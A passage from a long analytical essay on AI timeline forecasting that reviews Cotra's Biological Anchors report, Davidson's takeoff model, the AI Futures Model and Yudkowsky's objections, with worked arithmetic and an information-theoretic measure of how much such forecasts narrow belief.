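| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | $H$ between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
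| Genome | As many connections as the human genome has bytes, with $H$ of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | $H$ between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | $H$ between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

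The two extremes, the lifetime and evolution anchors, needed the most adjustment or guesswork. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineered devices usually compare poorly with their natural counterparts. It is also higher because a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that AI systems that already existed had used enough computation to be transformative, which they plainly weren't. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that their nervous systems each did, on average, as much computing as a nematode worm's.

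The second half of the model estimates when someone could afford the required computation. It assumes that in 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.

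A rough calculation combines the two halves of the model. A billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2020, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations at 2020 efficiency. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is about 24 doublings more. Changes in spending, prices and algorithms together provide 1.3 doublings a year, so reaching the anchor takes a little under 19 years, until about 2044. The cap on spending adds a year or two. The same arithmetic gives about 2037 for the short-horizon anchor and the mid-2050s for the long-horizon one.

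The full model does this for whole probability distributions and mixes the results according to the weights. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the report and its critics, the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because with enough time researchers would probably find a way to build transformative AI without enlarging the networks of 2020.

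Some inputs are measurements, including past hardware prices and the number of operations per connection in existing networks. The forecaster has to judge others, namely the horizon length, the weights, the allowance for inefficient design and the limit on spending. The rate of algorithmic progress combines measurement and judgement. Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that nobody has trained. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage in which she admits having done very little research on the matter. Her estimate later proved far too pessimistic about algorithmic progress.

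Because the model separates the causes, forecasters can change one and see how the date moves. If no developer ever spends more than $10 billion on a training run, the medium-horizon date in the rough calculation moves from the mid-2040s to about 2051. Outsiders can also check the parts one at a time, which they can't do with the slope of a single trend line. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with forecasts from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

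Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's leaders, argued for a more modest use of the report, to set bounds on the date. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers, he concedes that the method's many assumptions and uncertain estimates count against its reliability, but calls it the most informative forecast he knows. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. This seems a fair reading of a model whose anchors span thirteen powers of ten. The upper bound is more persuasive, since training one enormous network is a crude way to build AI, and any cleverer way would presumably take less computing power.

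Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. He expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of algorithm, which would make the calculation irrelevant and which no steady rate of "algorithmic progress" could represent. His objection applies to structural models in general, because they include only the causes their builders have thought of. An engineer modelling vacuum tubes in 1945, for example, would have left out the transistor.

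### Davidson: AI that speeds up its own development

Bio Anchors assumes that AI has no effect on AI research until the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. He kept the idea that a certain amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do any cognitive task people are paid for. In his model, AI takes over those tasks a few at a time.

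Davidson's best guess was that AGI would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, in line with Bio Anchors. A second parameter, the *effective FLOP gap*, is the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks divided by the amount needed to automate 20% of them. He set it at 10,000, so AI that can do 20% of tasks requires 10³² FLOP. The model calculates the compute needed for other percentages from these two numbers.

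In the simulation, hardware and software then improve and spending grows along historical trends until a developer carries out a training run large enough for, say, 10% automation. If there are also enough chips to run the trained model, AI takes over those tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Some of the automated tasks are part of hardware and software research, so both kinds of progress accelerate and the next threshold arrives sooner. Once AI has automated 6% of cognitive tasks, investors recognise its economic potential and spending rises faster.

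To turn research into progress, the model uses a *semi-endogenous growth* equation, which economists developed for technology in general. In the version that the AI Futures Model later adopted, it is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = R \cdot S^{-\beta}$$

where $S$ is software efficiency, $\dot S$ its rate of increase, $R$ the research effort and $\beta$ a measure of how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If effort stays constant, percentage growth slows down as $S$ rises. Steady exponential growth, which a fitted line takes for granted, requires research effort to grow exponentially too.

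Under the same equation, a one-time boost to research from AI speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles research effort once, and effort otherwise keeps growing as before. Progress doubles in speed at first, then slows to its old rate. With $\beta = 1$, software ends up one doubling ahead of where it would have been. AI can keep accelerating progress only if its contribution to research keeps rising, which depends on how fast automation spreads.

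With Davidson's best guesses, AI automates 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The dates probably differ by three years because 2040 comes from a single run with the best guesses, while a median comes from many runs with varied inputs. In both accounts, the forecast moves about a decade earlier, mostly because AI helps with the research.

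The historical rates of hardware and software progress are measured, but the 10³⁶, the gap of 10,000, the 6% at which investors react, and how easily AI labour can substitute for human labour across research tasks are guesses. Given these guesses, the model can estimate how long going from 20% to full automation will take (about three and a half years), which can't be estimated from a trend in training computation.

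One critic found a fault in the model's code. The code spaces all the thresholds according to the gap, including those under 20%, so raising the requirement for the hardest tasks while keeping the 20% threshold fixed lowers the requirement for the easiest ones. A user who believes the hardest tasks are much harder than Davidson thought might raise the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and leave the 20% threshold at 10³². The gap then grows to a factor of ten million, which widens the spacing everywhere and lowers the requirement for 5% automation from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. In the simulation, 6% automation arrives about two and a half years sooner, and so does the surge in investment.

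Davidson replied that the spacing of tasks on one side of the 20% mark is evidence about the spacing on the other. This is reasonable if a user is unsure how tasks are spaced in general, but it doesn't help a user who has learned something only about the hardest tasks. The critic's alternative code makes the lower thresholds fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, so early automation doesn't change. It has the opposite weakness, because evidence about later tasks never affects estimates for earlier ones.

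The critic's larger objection is to conclusions Davidson drew from the model. One was that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower passage from 20% to 100% automation means that AGI arrives earlier. The reasoning is that a slower passage goes with a wider gap, so partial automation starts sooner and has longer to speed up research. But this holds in the model because the user widens the gap and keeps the other parameters fixed. In reality, whatever slowed the passage might also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers. When the critic changed that parameter along with the gap, and removed the model's option of trading computation for training against computation for running the AI, a slower passage led to a later AGI. This is close to Lucas's point that changing one parameter may change others.

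*GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, replaces one of Davidson's fixed rules with economic behaviour. Investors respond to developments in AI throughout the simulation instead of waiting for automation to reach a set level, and they face a cost for expanding capital and computing capacity quickly. The AI Futures modellers report that *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with its median inputs.

### The AI Futures Model

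Davidson's model and *GATE* estimate the computation needed for AGI by comparison with the brain. By late 2025 the AI Futures Project thought benchmarks offered better evidence. Its December 2025 model keeps the feedback from AI into research but uses METR's time horizon to set the requirement for its first milestone, the Automated Coder. It then tracks coding separately from *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from their results.

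#### Coding

The modellers need to know how time horizon grows with effective compute rather than with release date. They therefore simulate how effective compute would have grown if people had done all the research, and use the simulation to convert each date into an amount of effective compute. They then extend the converted trend to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder requires, and the rest of the model uses the effective compute at that point as the requirement. According to an author's reply under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model uses time horizon only to set this requirement.

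The required horizon is a difficult judgement. Eli Lifland defended an estimate of around 130 years of work. A reviewer called even 125 years complete overkill for automating coding, and another modeller, who had set his own figure lower, agreed. One argument for a very long horizon is that real jobs rely on unwritten knowledge that METR's tidy tasks don't test, so an AI would have to do far better on those tasks to be equally useful at work.

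The shape of the curve matters as much as the target. Going from five hours to 130 working years takes about 16 doublings, or just over five years at a constant four months each. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same growth takes less than three years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. When Daniel Kokotajlo tried both shapes in the actual model, his preferred superexponential curve put the Automated Coder in 2029 and a plain exponential put it in 2034. An exponential with the faster recent doubling time of about four months, however, put it in 2030.

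Before the milestone, AI does only some of the coding. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows on a logarithmic scale. The curve reaches 100% at the requirement for the Automated Coder, and the modellers adjust its steepness to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. To get the total amount of coding work, they combine the labour on all tasks with the formula

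$$L = \left( \int_0^1 G_i^{\rho} \, di \right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $G_i$ is the human and AI labour on task $i$. The default value of $\rho$ is −2, which means that extra work on one task is a poor replacement for missing work on another.

Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks in unlimited quantity and the human programmers spread themselves over the rest. The formula then gives total coding labour of $(1-f)^{-1.5}$ times the original, so automating half the tasks multiplies it by 2.8 and automating 90% multiplies it by 32. The model then takes roughly the square root of the total, because a hundred programmers working side by side don't finish a project a hundred times sooner than one. This reduces the gains to 1.7-fold and 5.6-fold, which helps explain why the model predicts modest speed-ups until automation is nearly complete.

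#### Research taste and feedback

Researchers need computing power to run their experiments as well as code, so more coding labour helps less and less if the number of chips stays the same. The model combines coding labour and experiment computing into a rate of experiments, and multiplies it by research taste to get research effort:

$$R = \text{taste} \times \text{experiment rate}$$

The modellers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7. They assume that AI's position on this scale rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and that AI replaces human researchers once its taste exceeds theirs. AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when its taste equals that of the best human at the company.

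Research effort then enters the growth equation from Davidson's model, which gives a new level of software efficiency. Multiplying this by training compute gives effective compute. More effective compute leads to more automated coding and better research taste, which increase research effort again.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends largely on two numbers. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If better taste is the only thing that changes, research effort grows in proportion to $S^m$, and the growth equation becomes

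$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

When $m$ is larger than $\beta$, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. When $m$ is smaller, progress from taste alone slows down. With Lifland's settings, doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, although a growing supply of chips can still help the company reach superintelligence.

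A trend in time horizons includes none of this, and it can't be used to estimate the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that improves itself without people. The model can be, but with much less support from data. Its developers acknowledge that only some parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's results, the number of chips and the size of the workforce are measurements or estimates from records. The 90% interval for the effect of unlimited coding labour on the pace of research runs from 2 to 201. The assumption about how taste grows within the human range is supported by a survey with twelve responses, and nothing beyond that range can be measured yet. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on the speed of progress after the Automated Coder than on the date of its arrival.

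Both modellers adjusted the model's date. In December 2025 the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's 2029, and put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. They regard the model as a way to make their reasoning explicit, so that readers who disagree can change a parameter and see how much the date moves.

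METR's simpler model tests how much the forecast depends on the larger model's more speculative parts. Under conservative assumptions, it still projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development in late 2032, and most of its simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Its author therefore suspects that ordinary growth in computing and automation would be enough to produce extremely powerful AI, without the complete automation of coding or the superhuman taste that drive the larger model. However, the simpler model is derived from the larger one, so its results are not independent confirmation.

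#### Uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the group added the uplift and revenue versions, which don't rely on the weakest part of the December model, the horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

The uplift version uses the automation curve itself, which has three adjustable features. The modellers set the curve's present value from an estimate of present uplift and use their judgement to choose its shape. The third feature is the level of effective compute at which AI working alone becomes more valuable to the company than its human programmers. They choose this level so that uplift minus 1 grows as fast in the model as they think it is growing now. The requirement for the Automated Coder then follows from the curve, so the modellers don't have to specify a time horizon.

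For the revenue version, the modellers fit the leading AI company's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then extend this relationship to the revenue they guess such a company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. Because revenue here depends on capability rather than directly on the date, a slowdown in building data centres or a boost from automated research changes the forecast. The relationship leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of chips a company uses to serve customers. The modellers allow for these by hand, and assume that revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown about tenfold.

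The group gives the most weight to uplift because it is clearer what uplift an Automated Coder would bring than what time horizon it would have, although time horizon is easier to measure. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident after noticing that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share the rest of the model. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

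#### Changing the rules inside the model

Another correction in August dealt with a problem much like the one Lucas described. To convert METR's dates into effective compute, the earlier version assumed that recent progress was only as fast as people would have made it without AI. This was nearly true when AI gave little help. As the help grew, the assumption led the model to underestimate the effective compute behind each gain in time horizon. The model then applied this relationship to a future in which AI does much of the research, so it predicted the Automated Coder too early. The modellers replaced the assumption with a calculation that includes AI's present contribution.

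They also began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly, partly to estimate what would happen if a government reduced the computing power available for AI development. Lucas would have asked whether the model's parameters stay the same under such a policy. One of them measures how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows research, and the evidence for it comes from companies whose supply was growing fast. With fewer chips, researchers would probably turn to ideas that need less computing. Lifland had already said that the model omits this kind of shift, though he was thinking of companies with abundant AI labour. If researchers did adapt in this way, a cap on computing would delay the milestones by less than the simulation predicts.

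## The case that timeline reports return less than they take in

The AI Futures modellers can simulate a cap on computing power because they have put a number on every cause of progress they thought of. Sceptics object that too many of these numbers are guesses. To use a timeline report, a reader has to accept a long list of assumptions, and the resulting range of dates may be hardly narrower than what the reader already believed. Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in his 2021 dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had written Bio Anchors the year before.

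### Yudkowsky's three factors

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. One can write this as a condition. AGI becomes possible at the first time $t$ when

$$C(t) \geq R(K(t))$$

where $C$ is the available computing power, $K$ is knowledge, and $R$ is the computing power that AGI requires given that knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of $C$ going back decades. They have no agreed unit for $K$, and nobody had observed $R$ at any level of knowledge, because nobody had built an AGI.

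Knowledge tends to accumulate, so the requirement falls while the supply rises, and the two should eventually cross. Yudkowsky was confident that they would, but predicting when requires knowing both curves. A forecaster who doesn't know $K$ or $R$ can't get a date from $C$ alone, however regular its graph is.

He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the smartest person alive has an IQ of 190. The gap closes in 15 years if destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200, and in 90 years if it takes 250. Measuring the 18 months more carefully would not settle which figure is right.

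The imaginary Moravec answers that even a thousandfold error in his threshold moves the date by just 10 years, assuming that computing power doubles about once a year. Yudkowsky thinks the errors can be far larger. He suggests that someone in 1960 with an unlimited computer and the knowledge of the time might have got AGI only by rerunning evolution, which would have taken about 10⁴³ operations. Researchers have since learned to train networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the connections to reduce errors. He estimates that this cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about 10¹⁰. Hardware that doubled in power every year would have taken about 33 years to provide the same gain.

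Moravec's forecast shows how this can go wrong. His hardware projection was nearly right, since supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations a second in 2008. But his calculation left out training computation, and he couldn't have fixed that by widening his error bars. When he was writing, a programmer who wanted a computer to play chess wrote a chess program and ran it, with no separate training stage that used millions of times more computation than a single run. As late as 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models, because nobody had a standard way to get better predictions by putting the same effort into one large model.

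Cotra did include training, but her single rate of algorithmic progress, a halving of the computation required every two to three years, has to represent both $K$ and $R$. Yudkowsky tested that rate by applying it to the past. If algorithms improve at that pace, the techniques of 2006 should be able to match AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at the board game Go, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. He found this hard to believe because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

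The blogger Scott Alexander collects several replies to this test in *Biological Anchors*, and they are more informative than the dialogue itself. The researcher Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which extra computing power helps, and that returns fall off steeply beyond it. On this view, new algorithms help mainly by extending the range. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, offered figures from chess. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power the actual winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold. Hardware had therefore improved more than software, judged by what it took to win in 1995. But software matters far more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs can't reach it on any realistic amount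 of hardware.

Researchers can graph knowledge to some extent by measuring how much computation better methods save, so Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about that. But they can only measure the saving on tasks that machines already do, and in the chess example it varies greatly with the level of play. No machine performs at the level of AGI yet, so researchers can't measure the saving there, and Yudkowsky's point about $R$ still stands.

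Carl Shulman's more ambitious reply is that much of the progress in software happens because researchers get more computing power, which lets them run more experiments and makes new kinds of algorithm worth trying. If the right algorithm reliably turns up soon after the hardware for it, $K$ follows $C$ and a forecaster needs only one graph. His evidence is that computing power has grown by many powers of ten while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, found it suspicious that one smooth relation between computing power and performance should hold across very different algorithms. Shulman's claim is plausible for the deep learning era, but extending it to the future is an assumption, and much of a one-graph forecast depends on it.

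Yudkowsky also questions whether the brain is any evidence about $R$. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks AI will differ from the brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses electricity. Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if machines had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions and electricity doesn't. That seems a sufficient answer to the comparison with watts, though even when a quantity has risen with ability for decades, we may not be able to infer how much of it AGI needs.

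Trends in what models can do, such as METR's time horizon, reflect the combined effect of computing power and knowledge, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate the two. But the forecaster still faces an unknown requirement, which is now the capability threshold for an Automated Coder.

### Measuring what a forecast returns

The complaint that a report returns little can be made exact with a measure from information theory. The uncertainty in a forecast, in bits, is

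$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of arrival in year $i$. If $n$ years are equally likely, this comes to $\log_2 n$. A reader who considers 64 years equally likely has 6 bits of uncertainty. If a report narrows these to 16 equally likely years, 4 bits remain, and the report has given the reader 2 bits of constraint.

Now suppose the position of the 16-year window depends on one input with four equally defensible values, each of which puts the window in a different quarter of the 64 years. A modeller who picks one value will publish a 16-year window and an apparent gain of 2 bits. But picking one of four equally likely values adds $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the whole gain came from the pick. If the modeller averages over the four values instead, all 64 years are equally likely again and the gain is zero.

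If two defensible values for an input put the forecast windows 20 years apart, the average of the two forecasts covers 32 years and the gain is 1 bit. If the windows are only 4 years apart, they mostly overlap and the gain is 1.75 bits. A report can therefore contain guesses and still be informative, as long as reasonable changes to the guesses don't move the window far. If someone measures the input and rules out all but one value, the 2 bits are real knowledge, but they come from the measurement.

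Cotra averaged over many of her inputs, so her forecast is wide rather than falsely narrow (10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, nearly 80% by 2100). The part of it that falls before 2100 provides about 0.2 bits of information beyond the belief that every year from 2020 to 2100 is equally likely. This estimate assumes that the years within each interval between her published dates are equally likely. The full curve would give somewhat more, since it also varies within those intervals.

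*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It praises the report as a big step towards modelling what drives AI progress, but doubts that it should reduce uncertainty by much, even for someone who starts with a naive view. One reason is that the estimates of training computation span more than 20 powers of ten. One reader of the debate between Yudkowsky and Karnofsky called this the opposite of compression, because it takes many assumptions to reach a conclusion that rules out very little.

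However, the result in bits depends on what the reader believed before, and no starting point is so neutral that everyone must adopt it, including "every year to 2100 is equally likely". Yudkowsky makes a related point with a forecaster whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away. The forecast is spread over an enormous range, so by the formula it is extremely uncertain. But it also puts a probability of about 99% on no AGI in the next thousand years, which most people would call very confident.

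Karnofsky offered Bio Anchors mainly to people whose instinct is that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. Suppose such a person gives it a 5% chance by 2100 and, after reading Cotra, moves to 80%. The odds have gone from 19 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a 76-fold change. Yet by the formula this reader has become less certain, because 5% is closer to certainty than 80%. Bits of constraint measure how much a forecast narrows belief, so they don't measure the value of correcting a confident mistake.

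Karnofsky claimed much less for Bio Anchors when it came to readers who already expected AI within a few decades. He said that someone who expected AI early for reasons unrelated to biology would find no argument in the report for changing their date. He also said that Cotra's work had made his own timeline later by showing him that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought.

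### Where the narrowing comes from

The comparisons with biology alone leave the date very uncertain. A pessimist quoted in *Biological Anchors* complains that the seventeen orders of magnitude between the unadjusted lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor barely constrain anyone's expectations. Assumptions about growth in spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms turn this range of compute into a range of decades. At the 1.3 doublings a year in the rough calculation from Cotra's figures, effective compute grows by that much in about 43 years. At half that pace it would take 87 years, so the range of dates would be twice as wide and the forecast would carry one bit less information.

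The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that Bio Anchors is a long report resting on one assumption about hardware. The same rough calculation can test this. It puts the medium-horizon network in the mid-2040s. If the price of computing stopped falling in 2025 and everything else went on as assumed, the date would move to the early 2060s, more than fifteen years later. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve about as fast as prices would fall, so freezing algorithms instead gives the same date. Choosing the long training horizon over the short one also moves the date by almost twenty years. The biology does matter less than its share of the pages suggests, as nostalgebraist argued, but the date depends on algorithms and the training horizon as well as hardware.

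Alexander changed several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to one of the neural-network anchors, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed slower progress in hardware and faster progress in algorithms. The median date moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he considered a small change. The shift is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because faster algorithmic progress offset some of the delay from the other changes.

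He was more worried that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the Metaculus median of the time. All six anchors use the same trends in price, spending and algorithms, so an error in any of these trends would shift all six dates together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

Because modellers can choose their inputs, readers may also suspect that they settled on a date first and chose inputs to match. Yudkowsky cites Charles Platt's law, a half-serious rule that any forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, was 2050. *Biological Anchors* makes the same point with an imaginary scientist in 1858, who reasons that because the Moon travels through space, people will too once they can build a ship as big as the Moon. The largest ship is 200 metres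 long and ships double in length every 18 years. He estimates the Moon's size, poorly, at 350,000 metres. Ships need 10.8 doublings to reach that size, so he predicts spaceships in 2052. Alexander admits to choosing the numbers to get that year. With a 15-year doubling time, which the scientist could have defended just as well, the answer is about 2020.

The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that it didn't match the law well. When he dropped every forecast for a date after 2100, the fit improved, with a median of 25 years ahead. Karnofsky denied that Bio Anchors pushes people towards thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at medians of fifteen years or less. This is a good defence against Platt's law, but it doesn't answer the charge that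 the report constrains forecasts only weakly, since careful readers could accept it and still differ by 25 years.

Structural models of AI research face a similar complaint, that they restate their authors' intuitions. The forecast behind *AI 2027* includes an estimate of how long human researchers, without help from AI, would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters guessed 2 to 15 years, reasoning that such obstacles take years rather than decades to overcome. Their example was game-playing AI, which went from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learns from far less experience, in about a decade. A critic asked why the range shouldn't be 2 to 15 months, or 20 to 150 years. Using equations to work out what follows from the guess doesn't make the guess any better.

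A defender of the forecast answered that the guess at least draws on recent research, while anyone who expects much slower progress has to assume that methods that have been working will stop working. The defender also thought that people who predicted later dates had been surprised more often in recent years. Both points may be true, but they are reasons to trust the forecasters' judgement, not evidence that the model adds anything to it. A model adds something only when it combines inputs that people know separately and couldn't easily combine in their heads.

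### Setting a bound instead of a date

Near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, his imaginary Open Philanthropy retreats to saying that even if the calculation can't predict when AGI will arrive, it might still give a soft upper bound on the computation required. Its reasoning is that any method better than training one enormous network would only make AGI arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky replied that the enormous network might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model, scaled up to Cotra's estimate for a human brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. If so, being able to afford such a network would not guarantee advanced AI.

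His opponent then objects that if the calculation isn't an upper bound, Yudkowsky can't also say that it predictably gives too late a date. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point. He says that the biological calculation provides very little information about the date in either direction, and that his own view of AI separately leads him to expect advanced AI before 2050. His reasons for thinking 2050 is too late therefore depend on that separate view, which he doesn't set out in the dialogue.

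Karnofsky still thought the bound was useful. He thought a design not far from GPT's would probably be enough, given the computing power and decades to invent improvements, though he didn't believe the exact GPT design would be. Language models have since become much more capable than GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view, but developers have also changed how they train them, so nobody has cleanly tested Yudkowsky's prediction about 2021 methods.

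The bound requires fewer assumptions than the median. To get a median, Cotra had to assume that obstacles such as regulation and missing training data would delay AI by about as much as more efficient methods would speed it up. A forecaster setting an upper bound can ignore the more efficient methods but must still account for the obstacles. However, an upper bound gives little information about how early AI might come, which is what people who forecast early dates most want to know.

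An even more cautious bound comes from evolution, which did produce general intelligence. On Cotra's figures, even the evolution anchor gives roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. But the anchor counts only the computation in nervous systems, and evolution also needed an environment. Cotra thought the models would probably need more computation than their simulated surroundings, but she wasn't confident. If the surroundings need more, rerunning evolution would take more computation than the anchor counts, and the bound is too low.

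Another objection is that the bound of 10⁴³ operations is too large to matter, since a computer running on all the power of the Sun would need several months to perform that many. In the discussion that followed Karnofsky's reply, one commenter argued that such a bound still carries information. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between present computing power and the bound, each power of ten has a 5% chance when the bound is 20 powers away and a 2.5% chance when it is 40 away. Moving the bound from 40 to 20 therefore doubles the probability that the next few powers of ten will be enough, a gain of 1 bit of information.

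The opposing commenter thought this spread the probability over unrelated methods. Researchers often cut an algorithm's compute needs tenfold by refining it, but a reduction of twenty orders of magnitude usually comes from a different algorithm, whose needs are hard to predict from those of the crude one. A forecaster who knows that blind search would work knows that the problem has a solution, but perhaps not much about where between current levels and 10⁴³ the least compute-intensive solution lies.

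A bound on the computation needed gives a bound on the date only if computing keeps getting cheaper. A reader's comment under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives a reason to doubt that it will. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every 4 years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A leading factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion, and world output was about $85 trillion, so at those rates one factory would cost a full year of world output by around 2080. Factory costs would become a problem much earlier, since they would reach 1% of world output by about 2047, a few years before Cotra's median.

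Yudkowsky's argument therefore weakens the upper bound without refuting it. The bound holds if training very large networks works and computing prices keep falling for long enough. Readers can examine those two conditions directly, which is much easier than defending a median that also depends on the weights given to six anchors and on two opposite errors cancelling out.

### Whether to use such reports at all

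Yudkowsky went further and recommended discarding the calculation. He worried that a long, careful report with many alternative estimates makes readers trust its conclusion more, even when the method is wrong from the start. He thought nobody gets useful information about timing until AGI is perhaps two years away, and possibly not even then, so he advised people to adopt plans that work with no more warning than that.

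Alexander gave Cotra some weight for two reasons. Designs found by nature are usually better than human ones by a limited factor, often a few powers of ten, which makes the comparison with brains less mysterious. He also found Shulman's account of computing power persuasive. But his earlier belief was already an average of forecasts for the 2040s and the 2060s, so a new forecast for the 2050s hardly changed it.

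He also doubted that a change would have affected what anyone did. He thought funders in 2022 would have paid for promising safety projects lasting either five or thirty years, rather than having to choose between large sets of each. The value of a forecast depends on the decisions it could change as well as how many bits it supplies. It can be worth a great deal to someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year programme, but very little to people who would act the same way on any date in its range.

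People would still have timelines without the reports. Yudkowsky refused to name a year, saying that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse. He admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050, and he had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even bet on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His view also depends on how fast knowledge grows and how much computing power AGI needs. If not knowing these things invalidates Cotra's date, it's hard to see why it wouldn't invalidate his. Alexander compared updating on Yudkowsky's view to updating towards a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it.

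People who defend flawed models mostly agree that readers shouldn't simply believe the conclusions. One defender of *AI 2027*, who had spent over a decade in technology forecasting, ranked it among the best 1% of such reports. This forecaster valued it as a toy model that let people see the assumptions and try out different ones. Basing every input on data could even make such a model less useful, if it meant leaving out an important cause that nobody had measured.

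The argument over Bio Anchors supports this defence. It began as a disagreement about dates and led to a narrower one about whether a very large network, trained in roughly the current way, would stop improving. Evidence can help answer that question long before AGI arrives. Cotra's separate inputs have also helped her critics. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox used data from 2020 to 2025 to show that she and Davidson had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Yudkowsky published no comparable inputs for his own median, so nobody could check it in the same way.

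## How many assumptions each forecast needs

When forecasters publish their inputs, anyone can change one input and recalculate the date. Doing this for each input in turn compares methods more fairly than counting inputs does, because a forecast with thirty inputs may be sensitive to fewer of them than a forecast with three.

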